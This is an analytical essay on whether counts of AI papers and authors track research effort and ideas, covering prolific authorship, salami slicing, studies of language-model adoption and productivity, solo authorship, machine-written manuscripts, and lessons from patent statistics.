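Azad and Banu examined 87,137 papers at 11 AI conferences between 2014 and 2023, looking for people with at least five papers at the same conference in the same year. NeurIPS had more than 250 such authors in 2023. One person appeared on over 80 papers across the 11 conferences that year.

At CVPR, the main computer vision conference, about 1% of authors in 2023 had their names on more than half of the papers. By contrast, at IJCAI, which limits each author to eight submissions, authors with five or more papers contributed to less than 3% of the total in recent years.

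These figures use whole counting, which makes a few people look responsible for more of the literature than they are. If these CVPR papers had five authors each, only one of them prolific, the prolific group would get about 10% of the conference's fractional credit rather than over half. Also, when a conference accepts four times as many papers, more people will reach a fixed threshold of five papers even if every laboratory's share of the programme stays the same.

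The most prolific authors nevertheless account for a growing share of papers. In the arXiv data from Li and colleagues, 2,512 people earned credit for more than four papers in 2025, with credit for each paper split equally among its authors. They made up 0.8% of active authors and accounted for about 11% of all computer science preprints, up from roughly 7% for people above the same threshold in 2021.

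The trend extends beyond AI. Grove (2026), in *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*, reports that the number of people with at least 40 papers a year rose by 66% between 2019 and 2023, from 2,517 to 4,189, while publications as a whole rose by 15%. When the metascientist John Ioannidis and his coauthors asked some of the most prolific authors how they published so much, their answers included hard work, large research teams, many young researchers to mentor and very little sleep. Ioannidis also suspects that some receive authorship as a gift because of their seniority.

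Which of these explanations is right matters for measuring effort. If a professor joins 80 papers by supervising 80 hard-working students, many people did the work, and the author count already includes the students. Gift authorship adds names to papers without adding work. It leaves the number of papers unchanged but lengthens publication lists and increases the average team size. If the recipient would not otherwise have published that year, it also adds an active author who has done no research.

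### People missing from the averages

All of these studies calculate output per author, so researchers who published nothing are missing from both the paper count and the author count. Their experiments may have failed, reviewers may have rejected their papers, or their employers may keep results secret. *The State of NLP Literature* (2019), a study of an archive of natural language processing papers, has a similar problem when it tries to count the people active in the field, because some of them publish elsewhere and others may not have published for several years.

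A stable average per author can therefore coincide with rising output per researcher. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 600 of them together publish 300 papers in a given year. That is 0.5 papers per active author but 0.3 per researcher. Later, 800 of the same 1,000 researchers together publish 400 papers in a year. Papers per active author are still 0.5, but papers per researcher have risen by a third, to 0.4. Under the identity, all of the growth comes from a larger number of authors, although nobody has joined the field.

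Counting people over several years instead of one, as *The State of NLP Literature* does, reduces the problem because it includes those who publish every second or third year. It still misses people who never publish, and in a growing field a longer window includes more people who have already left.

Fanelli and Larivière also excluded anyone whose publications spanned less than fifteen years, because they wanted to study successful scientists. So their results can't show whether the share of researchers who drop out early has changed.

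A better starting point is a list of people drawn up independently of their publications. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* uses such a list of former trainees of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. The average number of articles per researcher stayed at 3.6 across three successive cohorts. The two later cohorts published fewer first-author articles than the earliest one, and the average number of authors per article more than doubled between 1995 and 2020. It is reassuring that these results agree with the author-based studies, but records from one elite biology institute are a poor substitute for similar records on machine learning.

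Growth in the number of authors on a single platform can greatly overstate growth in the workforce, because some new authors have already published elsewhere. This was true of about three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer science preprint between 2010 and 2024. Many had not used arXiv before, where the number of computer science papers grew 12.3-fold between 2010 and 2023, compared with only 2.0-fold in DBLP. Fanelli and Larivière met a similar problem in southern Europe, where first-author output seemed to rise sharply after 1980. They attribute this mostly to researchers switching from national journals to the English-language ones that their database covered.

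Also, not all authors are full-time researchers in the field. In 2024, about 26,000 people who had published only in other subjects posted their first computer science preprint. Nearly 40% came from the life sciences and medicine, and 35% from engineering. A doctor who supplies scans for an image classifier may spend only a few days on the paper but still counts as one active author.

Authorship rules also vary. Ioannidis told Grove that in epidemiology, one team may list three authors, another ten and another 500 for papers that take the same amount of work. If AI teams now credit more people for the same work, that explains part of the fall in fractional output per author.

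Weighting people by their fractional output can't solve this, because the weighted number of researchers would be the paper count in another form. The weights have to come from outside the publication record, such as from payrolls or surveys of how people spend their time.

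## Whether a paper still represents the same amount of work

Once coauthors share the credit, computer scientists publish about as many papers each as they used to. To get from there to the work behind a paper, we also need to know how much time authors spend on research:

effort per paper = research time per active author ÷ fractional papers per active author

Li and colleagues found that fractional papers per author on arXiv fell by about 15% between the early 2010s and the mid-2020s. If the average author still spends as much time on research each year, each paper now takes about 17% more work. If that time has fallen by more than 15%, each paper takes less work than it did. Publication records don't include authors' hours, so the evidence has to come from other signs that papers are getting smaller or larger.

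### Salami slicing

Critics call splitting one study into several papers "salami slicing". The smallest piece that a journal will still accept is the "least publishable unit", a phrase that the journalist William Broad introduced to readers of *Science* in 1981. One astronomer interviewed for *Insights into the effects of indicators on knowledge production in Astronomy* (2018) calls it the "minimum publishable unit".

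According to the astronomers, researchers slice their results into several papers because shorter papers take less time and are easier to publish, and because five papers on one subject can collect more citations than one. The main deterrent is gossip, since colleagues notice when somebody does it for two or three years in a row. Fear of gossip can also stop people from splitting results that readers would find clearer in separate papers.

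Splitting a study into several papers reduces the work per paper, but less than proportionally, because each paper needs its own introduction and replies to reviewers. Suppose the research takes ten months and each paper takes two months to write. One paper then takes twelve months in total, while two take fourteen, or seven months each. The paper count doubles and total effort rises by 17%, while effort per paper falls by 42%.

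The most direct way to detect slicing is to compare the text of papers by the same team. A program breaks each paper into short runs of words and counts how many appear in both. *Science or Slop?* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated papers, does this within a single paper, looking for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that repeat from an earlier section. But separate studies can legitimately share a description of the same method, and a careful team can reword the passages it reuses when slicing.

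Paraphrasing software tends to produce "tortured phrases", which are odd synonyms for technical terms. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026), which covers research on predicting where programs contain bugs, found such phrases in 2 of 101 sampled papers (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 7%). These phrases suggest disguised copying more than slicing, and they are too rare to distort a trend much. Even if papers containing them had risen from none to 7% of the literature over ten years, they would have added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of the paper count.

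In medicine, two papers on the same group of patients may well come from one study. A shared dataset is weak evidence of this in machine learning, where thousands of unrelated teams test their methods on the same public datasets. Shared training runs would be better evidence.

Paper length is also a weak indicator of whether researchers are splitting their studies. Splitting should make papers shorter, but the main machine learning conferences cap the main text at roughly eight to ten pages, and authors tend to use the full allowance however much work they have done. Several papers by one team on one topic may also point to splitting, but a large laboratory with many students produces the same pattern.

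Experts can tell some of these cases apart by reading the papers, but they disagree on how common slicing is. The astronomers' answers ranged from "it rarely happens" to "it happens all the time".

The evidence for machine learning is thin. Chen and colleagues argue that conferences have come to favour quantity over depth, and that the life cycle of AI research is now often shorter than seven months. When results go out of date that quickly, teams have a reason to publish partial results. But Chen and colleagues don't measure how much work each paper represents.

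### Larger teams, longer appendices and more computing

Several changes push up the effort per paper. Teams on computer science preprints are 80% larger than in the early 2010s, so each paper contains more work if each member contributes as much as before. Standards have also risen. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), an otherwise critical essay by insiders, acknowledges that the field had moved far beyond the standards of a decade earlier on matters such as reproducibility. A team that has to release working code, repeat its experiments and compare its method with more rivals does more work for the same paper. Much of this work goes in the appendix, which usually has no length limit at conferences.

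The length of an appendix is a poor measure of labour. A script can produce twenty tables almost as easily as two. With a downloaded trained model and a standard software library, a researcher may finish an experiment in an afternoon that would have taken weeks of programming in 2012. The number of experiments per paper could therefore increase while the human work per paper falls.

Computing is similarly ambiguous. A training run on a thousand processors adds greatly to the effort behind a paper if the modeller counts computing as research effort, but only a little if effort means labour, because the run doesn't need a hundred times as much attention as a run on ten. There are so few systematic measurements of any of these changes that nobody can say whether they outweigh slicing.

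### How slicing and team growth can cancel out

A hypothetical field carries out 50 studies a year. At first, each study has two full-time researchers, who write one paper about it. Ten years later, each study has four authors, who split the results into two papers. The two extra authors might work full time, or they might be people whom the team would once have thanked in the acknowledgements and whose contribution is small enough to ignore.

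| | Start | Later, extra authors work full time | Later, extra authors do almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Papers | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Active authors | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Papers per author, fractional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Person-years of work | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Person-years per paper | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In both versions, the numbers of papers and authors double, and papers per author stay the same. But total work doubles in one version, while in the other it stays the same and the work per paper halves. If a modeller finds that paper and author counts grow at the same rate, this is only weak evidence that both track effort, because splitting work into more papers inflates the paper count and listing minor contributors as authors inflates the author count.

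The resulting error may still be small next to the growth of AI research. In the AI categories that Li and colleagues studied, papers grew about 42-fold over thirteen years and authors about 46-fold. Even if the average author's research time had halved over the same period, a large drop, total effort would still have grown about 23-fold. Effort would then have grown at a continuously compounded rate of 24% a year, against 29% for papers.

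### Output after researchers adopt language models

Language models could reduce the work behind a paper much faster than changes in team size or publishing habits could. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for such an effect in 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the human and machine versions. They used these frequencies to estimate how much of a later abstract reads like a model's output. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract exceeded a threshold, and compared adopters' monthly output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted.

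Adopting language models was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. The increases were larger for people who probably write English as a second language. On arXiv, output rose by 43.0% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, and by 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This fits the view of Kusumegi and colleagues that the models have so far helped most with writing.

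Saved writing time may not explain all of the increase, though. If people work the same hours as before, a 36.2% rise in output means each paper takes 27% less time. For writing to account for all the time saved, it would have to make up at least 27% of the work on a paper, and a model would have to do nearly all of that writing.

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) shows that the method would find a gain even if language models made no difference, because it dates adoption by the first paper that triggers the detector. An author who submits five papers in a month has five chances to trigger it, so the month of first detection tends to be busy. The month before contains no flagged papers by definition, so it tends to be quiet. Kusumegi and colleagues use that month as their baseline, which makes a return to normal output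 look like an increase.

Suppose an author submits one paper a month on average, with random variation, and the detector flags 30% of papers at random. In the month before the first flag, only unflagged papers can appear, so the author averages 0.7 papers. In the months after adoption, any paper can appear, and the average returns to one. Output seems to have risen by 43% (1 / 0.7 = 1.43), although the author's habits haven't changed.

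Renault and colleagues simulated 100,000 authors whose output did not respond to adoption. The first-detection rule still produced a statistically significant gain in 99.8% of cases, compared with 4.9% when they assigned adoption dates at random. They then repeated the original analysis on arXiv data and found an average gain of about 43%. The gain was 45% when they replaced the detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", and 35% when they used random flags. Applying the original detector to papers from before ChatGPT existed gave a gain of 12%.

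These results don't rule out a real effect, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that they do. In *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but argue that it explains only part of the gain. The size of the bias depends on how often the detector flags a paper. The random flags in the comment marked 10% to 30% of papers, whereas the detector marks 14.7% at its looser threshold and 5.4% at its stricter one. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore flagged papers at random at the detector's own rates and measured how far the gain found with the real detector exceeded the gain found with random flags.

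They also made comparisons that avoid the problem. In one, they compared the output of authors whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. The same comparison on pre-ChatGPT data showed almost no change. In another, they included later adopters in the control group so that the bias would affect both groups.

| Comparison | Gain in output |
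|---|---|
| Original study, arXiv | 36.2% |
| Excess over random flags, looser threshold | 13% |
| Excess over random flags, stricter threshold | 20% |
| 2024 against 2022, looser threshold | 17.3% |
| 2024 against 2022, stricter threshold | 25.1% |
| Control group with later adopters | 7% |

The reply makes a good case that adopters really published more, but also suggests that the original 36.2% was too high. It is still unclear whether language models caused the increase. For example, a researcher who wins a large grant may hire students, publish more and start using a language model in the same year. The comparison of 2024 with 2022 also has no control group, so it would include any general rise in submissions.

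None of these estimates applies directly to machine learning. Kusumegi and colleagues left out the core AI fields to separate the effect of the tools from the boom in AI research. Their data also end before more capable reasoning models arrived. In computer science as a whole, average output per author barely changed between 2022 and 2025. One possible reason is that language models also help people publish who otherwise would not have, which would increase the number of authors instead.

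In the part of their study that covers machine learning, Kusumegi and colleagues compared reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference in 2024 with the complexity of the writing, measured by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with higher scores among papers without signs of AI assistance, but with lower scores among papers that showed such signs. Complex, polished prose used to be a rough sign that a team had taken care over its work, but it would now be hard to correct a paper count by estimating effort from the text.

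### Researchers who no longer need a coauthor

A language model that can write code and analyse data may also take over work that a coauthor used to do. Matsui (*Return of the solo author*, 2026) looked for evidence of this in OpenAlex, a database of over 300 million scholarly works. The share of papers with a single author had been falling for decades. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the decline slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields.

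In computer science, the annual change in the share rose by about 1.7 percentage points, so a share that had been falling by one point a year would now be rising by 0.7. The change was similar in mathematics and psychology, but there was almost none in chemistry and physics, where much of the work depends on laboratories and large instruments.

New authors don't fully explain the return to solo work. The chance that an active author would publish a solo paper in a given year had been falling by about 0.9 percentage points annually, but that decline stopped or reversed after 2022. This held when Matsui adjusted for authors' field, seniority, citations and productivity. The change was at least as strong among people who had never published alone. Their solo papers covered a narrower range of subjects than their earlier joint work but stayed close to it, so new interests probably don't fully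 explain the change. Solo papers in general also shifted slightly towards computational topics.

Matsui describes the evidence as correlational, and some of it is weaker than the headline figures. Among journals and conferences that the database covered continuously from 2018 to 2024, the decline in solo papers slowed sharply but did not reverse. The rebound in solo papers was largest for preprints, which could be due to machine-written papers that took little work as well as to researchers needing less help. Matsui also finds a rebound in peer-reviewed papers, but can't rule out that paper mills, which sell ready-made papers, produced some of them.

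If coauthors are being replaced, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of authors. Suppose 100 researchers used to work in pairs and publish 50 papers a year, and each can now finish a similar study alone in the same time. They would then publish 100 papers a year, each with half the human work. A modeller who measures effort by counting papers would record a doubling, while one who counts authors would record no change. Contaldi's figures for mathematics already show part of this pattern, with the average team shrinking as the number of preprints doubled. In computer science, solo papers remain a small minority, and the average team is still much larger than in the early 2010s.

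### Papers written largely by AI systems

Some authors now leave most of the work on a paper to AI. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) declares that language models drafted the manuscript, including the declaration, and that the author does not write code. An AI agent typed many of the measured values into the text, and the author read it through the agent's Korean summaries and translations. A bibliographic database will record one author and one paper, just as it would if a scholar had spent a year on the same study.

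Agents4Science, a conference for papers with AI systems as the main authors, has a small collection of openly machine-written research. *Science or Slop?* counts 247 submissions, only 18 of which included the manuscript's source files. The share of machine-written papers at ordinary machine learning conferences is much harder to establish, because authors have little reason to admit to it and detectors only analyze wording. The detector that Kusumegi and colleagues built flags nearly three times as many papers at its looser threshold as at its stricter one. At either threshold, a flagged abstract may describe research that people did without AI.

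The most extreme case so far comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They form 372 families of related results, and a family may include consequences or alternative proofs of its main result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems.

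OpenAI says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, wants people to treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

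If OpenAI's account is roughly right, we can infer almost nothing about human labour from the number of manuscripts. At the recent computer science rate of half a paper per author a year, 722 papers would represent about 1,400 people working for a year. At three hours for each of the 4,000 problems, including those it failed to solve, the model ran for about 12,000 hours. Six people work that many hours in a year, although an hour of a model's time is hardly equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. People built the model and edited at least one of the manuscripts, but that labour bears no fixed relation to the number of papers. OpenAI could presumably have produced twice as many by running the model for longer.

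Even choosing the problems may have taken little human work. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or go against what experts believed.

Where such papers appear also affects the count. OpenAI put the manuscripts on the software-hosting site GitHub, so a count of arXiv preprints would miss all of them. Their number equalled about 9% of the arXiv mathematics submissions that Contaldi counted for September 2026, so posting them on arXiv could have noticeably raised the field's monthly total.

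Much of the remaining human work comes after publication. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised 14 more. About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have to check the rest themselves. Infobae reports that Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Mathematicians who spend hours finding those errors will rarely get a paper out of it.

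Machine learning has no general equivalent of Lean, since checking an experimental result usually means running the experiment again. Leaving AI-written papers out of the count would keep it closer to human labour, but if AI systems do a growing share of the research, their work belongs in research effort too, and the count would understate how fast effort is growing. Measuring the AI share requires records of how much computing went into research, including failed attempts. For the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI has published the average computing time but not the time for each problem.

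## Paper counts as a measure of ideas produced

Using publications to measure idea output means treating each paper as a unit of new knowledge. The argument for this is that a journal or conference publishes a paper only after its authors claim something new and reviewers accept the claim. Papers can also be counted without a model. By contrast, Erdil and colleagues point out that most measures of efficiency are latent, meaning that people infer them from a model, so estimates of past progress can change when the model does.

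Griliches (1990) remarks in his survey *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* that the standard of novelty for a patent is not very high, and is probably similar to the standard for journal articles in most fields. The standard for patents also varies between patent offices. France granted over 90% of applications until the mid-1970s, but Germany granted only about 35%, so the average German patent had passed a stricter test.

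### Four premises and their hard cases

Let N be the number of papers, d the share of them that duplicate other papers, v the average amount of usable new knowledge in the rest, and s the share of new knowledge that researchers publish. Then

idea output = v × (1 − d) × N / s

The number of papers grows at the same rate as idea output if papers contain a steady number of ideas, the ideas are of comparable size, few papers duplicate ideas from others, and the share of ideas that gets published stays constant.

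Negative results are hard to reconcile with the premise that one paper means one idea. Suppose a team spends six months testing a promising training method, finds that it doesn't work on large models and publishes the result. The paper count rises by one, but the technology is no better. The paper may still save other teams from repeating the experiment later.

Benchmark papers are even harder to classify. They supply a new test but often no method for doing better on it, so they add nothing to algorithmic efficiency when they appear, though hundreds of later methods may depend on that test. Neither kind of paper distorts the trend if its share of the literature is steady. But if the share of papers that propose a working method fell from 80% to 60% over ten years, the paper count would overstate the growth in such methods by about 2.9 percentage points a year.

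In *Inventive Activity*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1962) distinguishes four ways to measure the size of an invention: the technical problem it overcame, the further inventions it made possible, the resources it used up, and its contribution to the economy. These measures can rank inventions differently. He suspected that the Bessemer converter had solved a harder problem than the open-hearth furnace, but the open-hearth furnace became the basis of modern steelmaking.

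Patents can differ enormously in value. Griliches describes a 1957 survey of US patent owners. Among patents that were in use and had brought in money, the mean gain was $577,000 and the median about $25,000, because a few patents were worth far more than the rest.

Paper counts can still be useful when papers vary in value, because the formula only requires a stable average, and chance differences in the average shrink as the number of papers grows. Estimates from patent renewals put the standard deviation of patent values at up to 3.6 times the mean. If papers vary as much, the total value of 50 papers on a narrow topic would typically differ from its expected value by about 51%, but the total for 12,000 papers would differ by only about 3%. However, the economist F. M. Scherer fitted the survey data with a curve so skewed that it had no finite mean. If paper values followed such a distribution,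 their average would not stabilize, however many papers were counted.

A gradual change in the average paper's contribution is a bigger problem for a whole field. In the law of motion, each idea improves the technology by a constant percentage, so ten times as many ideas should make it improve ten times as fast. If a technology was improving at 20% a year (continuously compounded) and the number of papers then rose tenfold, it should improve at 200% a year, or become more than seven times better each year. If progress hasn't accelerated that much, the average paper contributes a smaller percentage than it used to.

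Duplicates are hardest to count when two groups independently publish the same method. Kuznets argues that two identical inventions take more inventive input than one, and perhaps as much as two different inventions, but make only one addition to knowledge. A single count therefore can't correctly measure both research effort and ideas produced.

Counting duplicates as output also hides the duplicated effort, or "stepping on toes", that λ is meant to capture. If the number of teams doubles and they all publish, the paper count doubles even when some teams pursued the same result, and the modeller will conclude that λ is 1. Reviewers catch some repetition, but machine learning conferences generally don't penalise authors for overlooking work that appeared just before the deadline.

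Using paper counts to measure growth in ideas assumes that the share of ideas published stays steady. If companies keep more and more of their better training methods secret, that share falls, and the paper count understates the growth in both ideas and effort.

### What patents turned out to measure

Economists have had a similar argument about patents. Jacob Schmookler, who pioneered their use, first treated them as a measure of inventive output. In the early 1950s he compared the number of US patents with economy-wide productivity growth and found little correlation. According to Griliches, he kept using the data but changed his interpretation of them. In his later work he treated patents as an index of inventive activity, which he thought could be measured in hours of work and was therefore mainly an input.

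Griliches sets out the problem in two equations. R is research spending, K is the new knowledge it produces, and P is the number of patents:

K = R + u

P = aK + w

Here u stands for everything that makes research more or less productive than expected from its budget, and w for chance variation in patent filing. Substituting the first equation into the second gives P = aR + au + w. Patents can measure input if they follow R, but they are useful as a separate measure of output only if they also reflect u.

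In the studies Griliches reviews, research spending typically accounts for about 90% of the variation in patents between firms. He takes this as evidence that patents are a good measure of knowledge, since under his assumptions they should be even more closely related to knowledge than to spending. But we would see the same correlation if every firm filed a fixed number of patents per million dollars, regardless of what its researchers found. Spending accounts for only about 30% of the variation within a single firm over time, and changes over time are what matter for modelling growth.

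A better test is whether patents help to predict some benefit of research, such as a firm's stock market value, once we know how much the firm spent. Griliches found that patents did help in an early study of a small sample of firms, but Ariel Pakes later found that changes in patenting unrelated to research spending had no significant effect on market value. In Manuel Trajtenberg's study of CT scanners, plain patent counts tracked the firms' research spending, and so looked more like a measure of input, while counts weighted by citations tracked the benefits to users.

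Patent counts can also reflect how many patents the patent office is able to process. US patent grants peaked around 1970 and fell for most of the decade, which fed fears that inventors were running out of ideas. Griliches shows that the number of applications had hardly changed. The number of grants followed the number of examiners almost one for one, and it dipped sharply in 1979 because the office had no money to print the patents it had approved. Similarly, a conference that recruits more reviewers and books a larger venue can publish more papers without any change in what researchers have discovered.

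The longer-term trend is harder to explain. After adjusting for research spending, Griliches estimates that patenting by US residents declined by 1–2% a year between the mid-1950s and 1987. He attributes this to a change in what a patent means rather than to diminishing returns. As wages rose, for example, dealing with the patent office became more expensive, so companies may have stopped patenting minor inventions.

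Renewal fees provide some support, since owners keep paying them only for patents they consider valuable. Between 1965 and 1975, the number of patents per scientist fell sharply in France, Germany and Britain. But Mark Schankerman and Pakes estimated that the total value of patent rights per scientist was stable in Germany and Britain and dropped only slightly in France, which implies that the average patent became more valuable.

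Changes in the mix of industries seem to explain much less. Schmookler had suggested that research was moving into industries that rely more on secrecy, but Griliches calculated that the changing mix had an effect of only about 3% over two decades.

Mendonça, Confraria and Godinho (2021), in *Appropriating the returns of patent statistics*, traced nearly 2,000 articles that built on the survey and found that the uses and limits of patent data were still a core issue three decades later.

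### Papers and citations per research dollar

In *Measuring Science* (1996), Griliches and the economist James Adams compared US universities' research spending with the papers they published and the citations those papers received. The official statistics implied sharply diminishing returns, because spending had grown much faster than the number of papers. The apparent decline in returns came from the choice of journals, and it disappeared when they switched to a dataset that added journals over time.

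The cost of academic research was rising much faster than prices in general, and also faster than the cost of industrial research. Counting the whole increase as inflation lowers the measured growth in real research effort, and so weakens the evidence of diminishing returns. But research can also become more expensive because the remaining problems need more people and better equipment. Griliches had noted the same difficulty with patents. If the real cost of research had risen by 3–4% a year more than the standard price indices showed, that would explain most of the fall in patents per research dollar. But it is hard to distinguish such a rise from ideas getting harder to find.

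For individual universities, the results were less favourable. Adams and Griliches estimated by what percentage output rises when research input rises by 1%:

| Research input | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Number of scientists and engineers | 0.8 | 0.9 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a university that doubles its research spending publishes about 41% more papers. With an elasticity of 0.8, a university that doubles its scientific staff publishes about 74% more. Adjusting for lasting differences between universities' departments lowered the estimates further.

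*Research Productivity in a System of Universities* (Adams and Griliches, 1996), a companion study of eight fields in the 1980s, found the same contrast. In each field as a whole, papers and citations grew about as fast as research spending, except in mathematics and agriculture. At single universities, returns to research spending diminished in nearly every case.

Two explanations have been offered for why paper counts appear to respond less to spending in a single department than across a whole field. One is that universities learn from one another, so a department benefits from spending elsewhere, which is included in the field's total but not in the department's own accounts. The other is that the accounts often assign money to the wrong university or field. Misassigned money doesn't produce papers where it is recorded, which makes the effect of actual spending look weaker than it is.

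If papers measure idea output, the law of motion implies that their growth rate should equal λ × g_I − β × g_A, where g_I and g_A are the growth rates of effort and technology. If papers across whole fields grow as fast as effort and λ is 1, then β must be zero, and ideas are not getting harder to find. If λ is 0.75, β must be negative, so each advance makes the next one easier. Before accepting either conclusion, we should check whether paper counts could have grown at a different rate from effort.

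### The circularity objection

People publish papers partly because they have found something and partly because their careers require it. A doctoral student may need three papers to graduate, and the large conferences set deadlines at the same time every year. If these pressures determine how much people publish, using papers to measure ideas becomes circular:

1. Each researcher writes q papers a year, where q depends on career rules and deadlines.
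2. A field with I researchers therefore publishes q × I papers.
3. The modeller takes this number as the field's idea output.
4. Output divided by effort is then q × I / I = q.
5. Ideas don't appear anywhere in q, so measured research productivity stays constant even if they are running out.

Consider a hypothetical field in which useful ideas become twice as hard to find over a decade:

| | Start | Ten years later |
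|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Useful ideas | 100 | 100 |
| Papers per researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Useful ideas per researcher | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Suppose research productivity halves, but researchers still meet their quota of papers by writing up smaller findings. A modeller who counts papers as ideas would find constant returns. If universities then raised the quota by 20%, the modeller would conclude that ideas had become 20% easier to find.

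The best reply is that if reviewers require a fixed amount of novelty, researchers who run out of good ideas will miss their quotas, and papers per researcher will fall. On this view, a stable number of papers per researcher is evidence that researchers have kept producing good ideas.

Some evidence suggests that output per person isn't fixed. Adams and Griliches found that doubling a university's scientific staff less than doubles the number of papers it publishes. Adams and Clemmons (2006) found that the faculty at 102 leading US universities grew by 0.6% a year between 1981 and 1999, while papers and citations per researcher grew by 1.4–6.7% a year.

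These results count against a rigid quota, but we would also expect them if universities had gradually come to demand more publications. The reply also depends on reviewers applying the same standard every year, and they have no fixed scale. They compare each submission with other recent work and with the other submissions. A conference that accepts the best quarter of its submissions will accept four times as many papers when it receives four times as many, even if the average quality has dropped.

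Griliches's equations suggest a way to test whether papers measure ideas. If papers do, a field's technology should improve unusually fast in years when the field publishes unusually many papers for its number of researchers. If papers only reflect effort and quotas, the technology should improve no faster in those years.

### Applying the output view to AI

Some people look in the papers themselves for signs that AI ideas are getting harder to find. They start from Benjamin Jones's argument that reaching the frontier takes ever more learning. If he is right, researchers should specialise and work in larger teams, and their papers should draw on more previous work. Papers from a dozen long-running AI journals and conferences fit this pattern. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose between the 1980s and 2023, and both rose faster among prominent arXiv preprints.

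Longer reference lists and larger teams are not strong evidence that research problems are getting harder. A growing field has more work to cite, and search tools make it easier to find. Students who need more publications can get them by joining one another's projects, which makes teams larger. Researchers may also collaborate more as they become more senior, so teams could grow because the authors are older on average. Studies of mathematics and economics have avoided this effect of seniority by looking only at people's first publications.

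A more direct approach is to compare the growth in papers with the growth in researchers. If every paper represents one idea, equal growth means that each idea takes as much work to find as before, while faster growth in papers means that ideas are getting easier to find.

If paper counts measure ideas produced, whether ideas are getting easier or harder to find depends on who counts as a researcher. Chen and colleagues found that AI papers per professor doubled within a decade, which would mean that ideas have become twice as easy to find. Li and colleagues divided the papers among all their authors and found that output per author fell 9.5% over thirteen years. This would mean that research productivity has declined by about 0.8% a year.

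Besiroglu measured output by benchmark results and estimated a much steeper decline, of 4–26% a year. His topics and period differ from Li and colleagues', so the figures are not strictly comparable. But a large gap in this direction is to be expected if the circularity objection is right, since authors can keep publishing at the same rate while each paper contributes less to performance.

### Counting concepts instead of papers

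If quotas fix the number of papers, researchers can count the ideas in them instead. The information scientist Staša Milojević tried this in 2015 using the titles of scientific papers. Her method splits each title at punctuation marks and at common words with no technical meaning, such as "about" or "using", and treats each remaining phrase as a concept. If a phrase is longer than three words, it keeps only the last three. The title "Protein measurement with the Folin phenol reagent" contains two concepts, "protein measurement" and "Folin phenol reagent".

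For each year, the program reads titles in random order until it has collected 10,000 phrases, then counts how many are different. The fixed sample size matters because a larger literature contains more repetition even if its range of subjects stays the same. Suppose a field always has 5,000 topics and each paper picks one at random. A thousand papers would cover about 910 different topics and 2,000 papers about 1,650, so doubling the number of papers would raise the number of topics seen by only 82%.

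In data covering all of science, the number of distinct concepts per 10,000 generally rose during the twentieth century, with some ups and downs between 1935 and 1975. Growth later slowed gradually to a halt, and the latest figures show a slight decline, even as the number of papers kept growing. Carayol, Lahatte and Llopis (2019) found a similar pattern in the keywords that authors choose for their own papers. Between 1999 and 2013, publications grew exponentially while the number of different keywords grew more slowly. The study did not use a fixed sample size, however, so repeated keywords could explain at least part of the gap.

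Milojević's measure avoids the circularity, because researchers who fill their quotas with minor variations on one subject will keep using the same phrases. But it measures how varied subjects are at one time, not how many are new. If 6,000 of the 10,000 phrases are distinct this year and 6,000 are distinct ten years later, the measure shows no growth, even if all the later concepts are new.

Titles are also a rough guide to ideas. If two groups give the same method different names, the count rises by two, and a much faster way to do something familiar may not raise it at all. Every concept also has equal weight, so when "transformer" became the name of a neural network design in 2017, it added no more to the count than the name of a variant that nobody used again.

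## Counting papers by their citations

A plain paper count gives a forgotten workshop note the same weight as a paper whose method thousands of researchers use. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, the historian Derek de Solla Price (1951) accepted equal weights for measuring research activity, provided that the distribution of merit among papers stays roughly the same over time. He also found that sudden advances by individual researchers had no significant effect on the growth of the literature, which suggests that paper counts are a poor measure of ideas.

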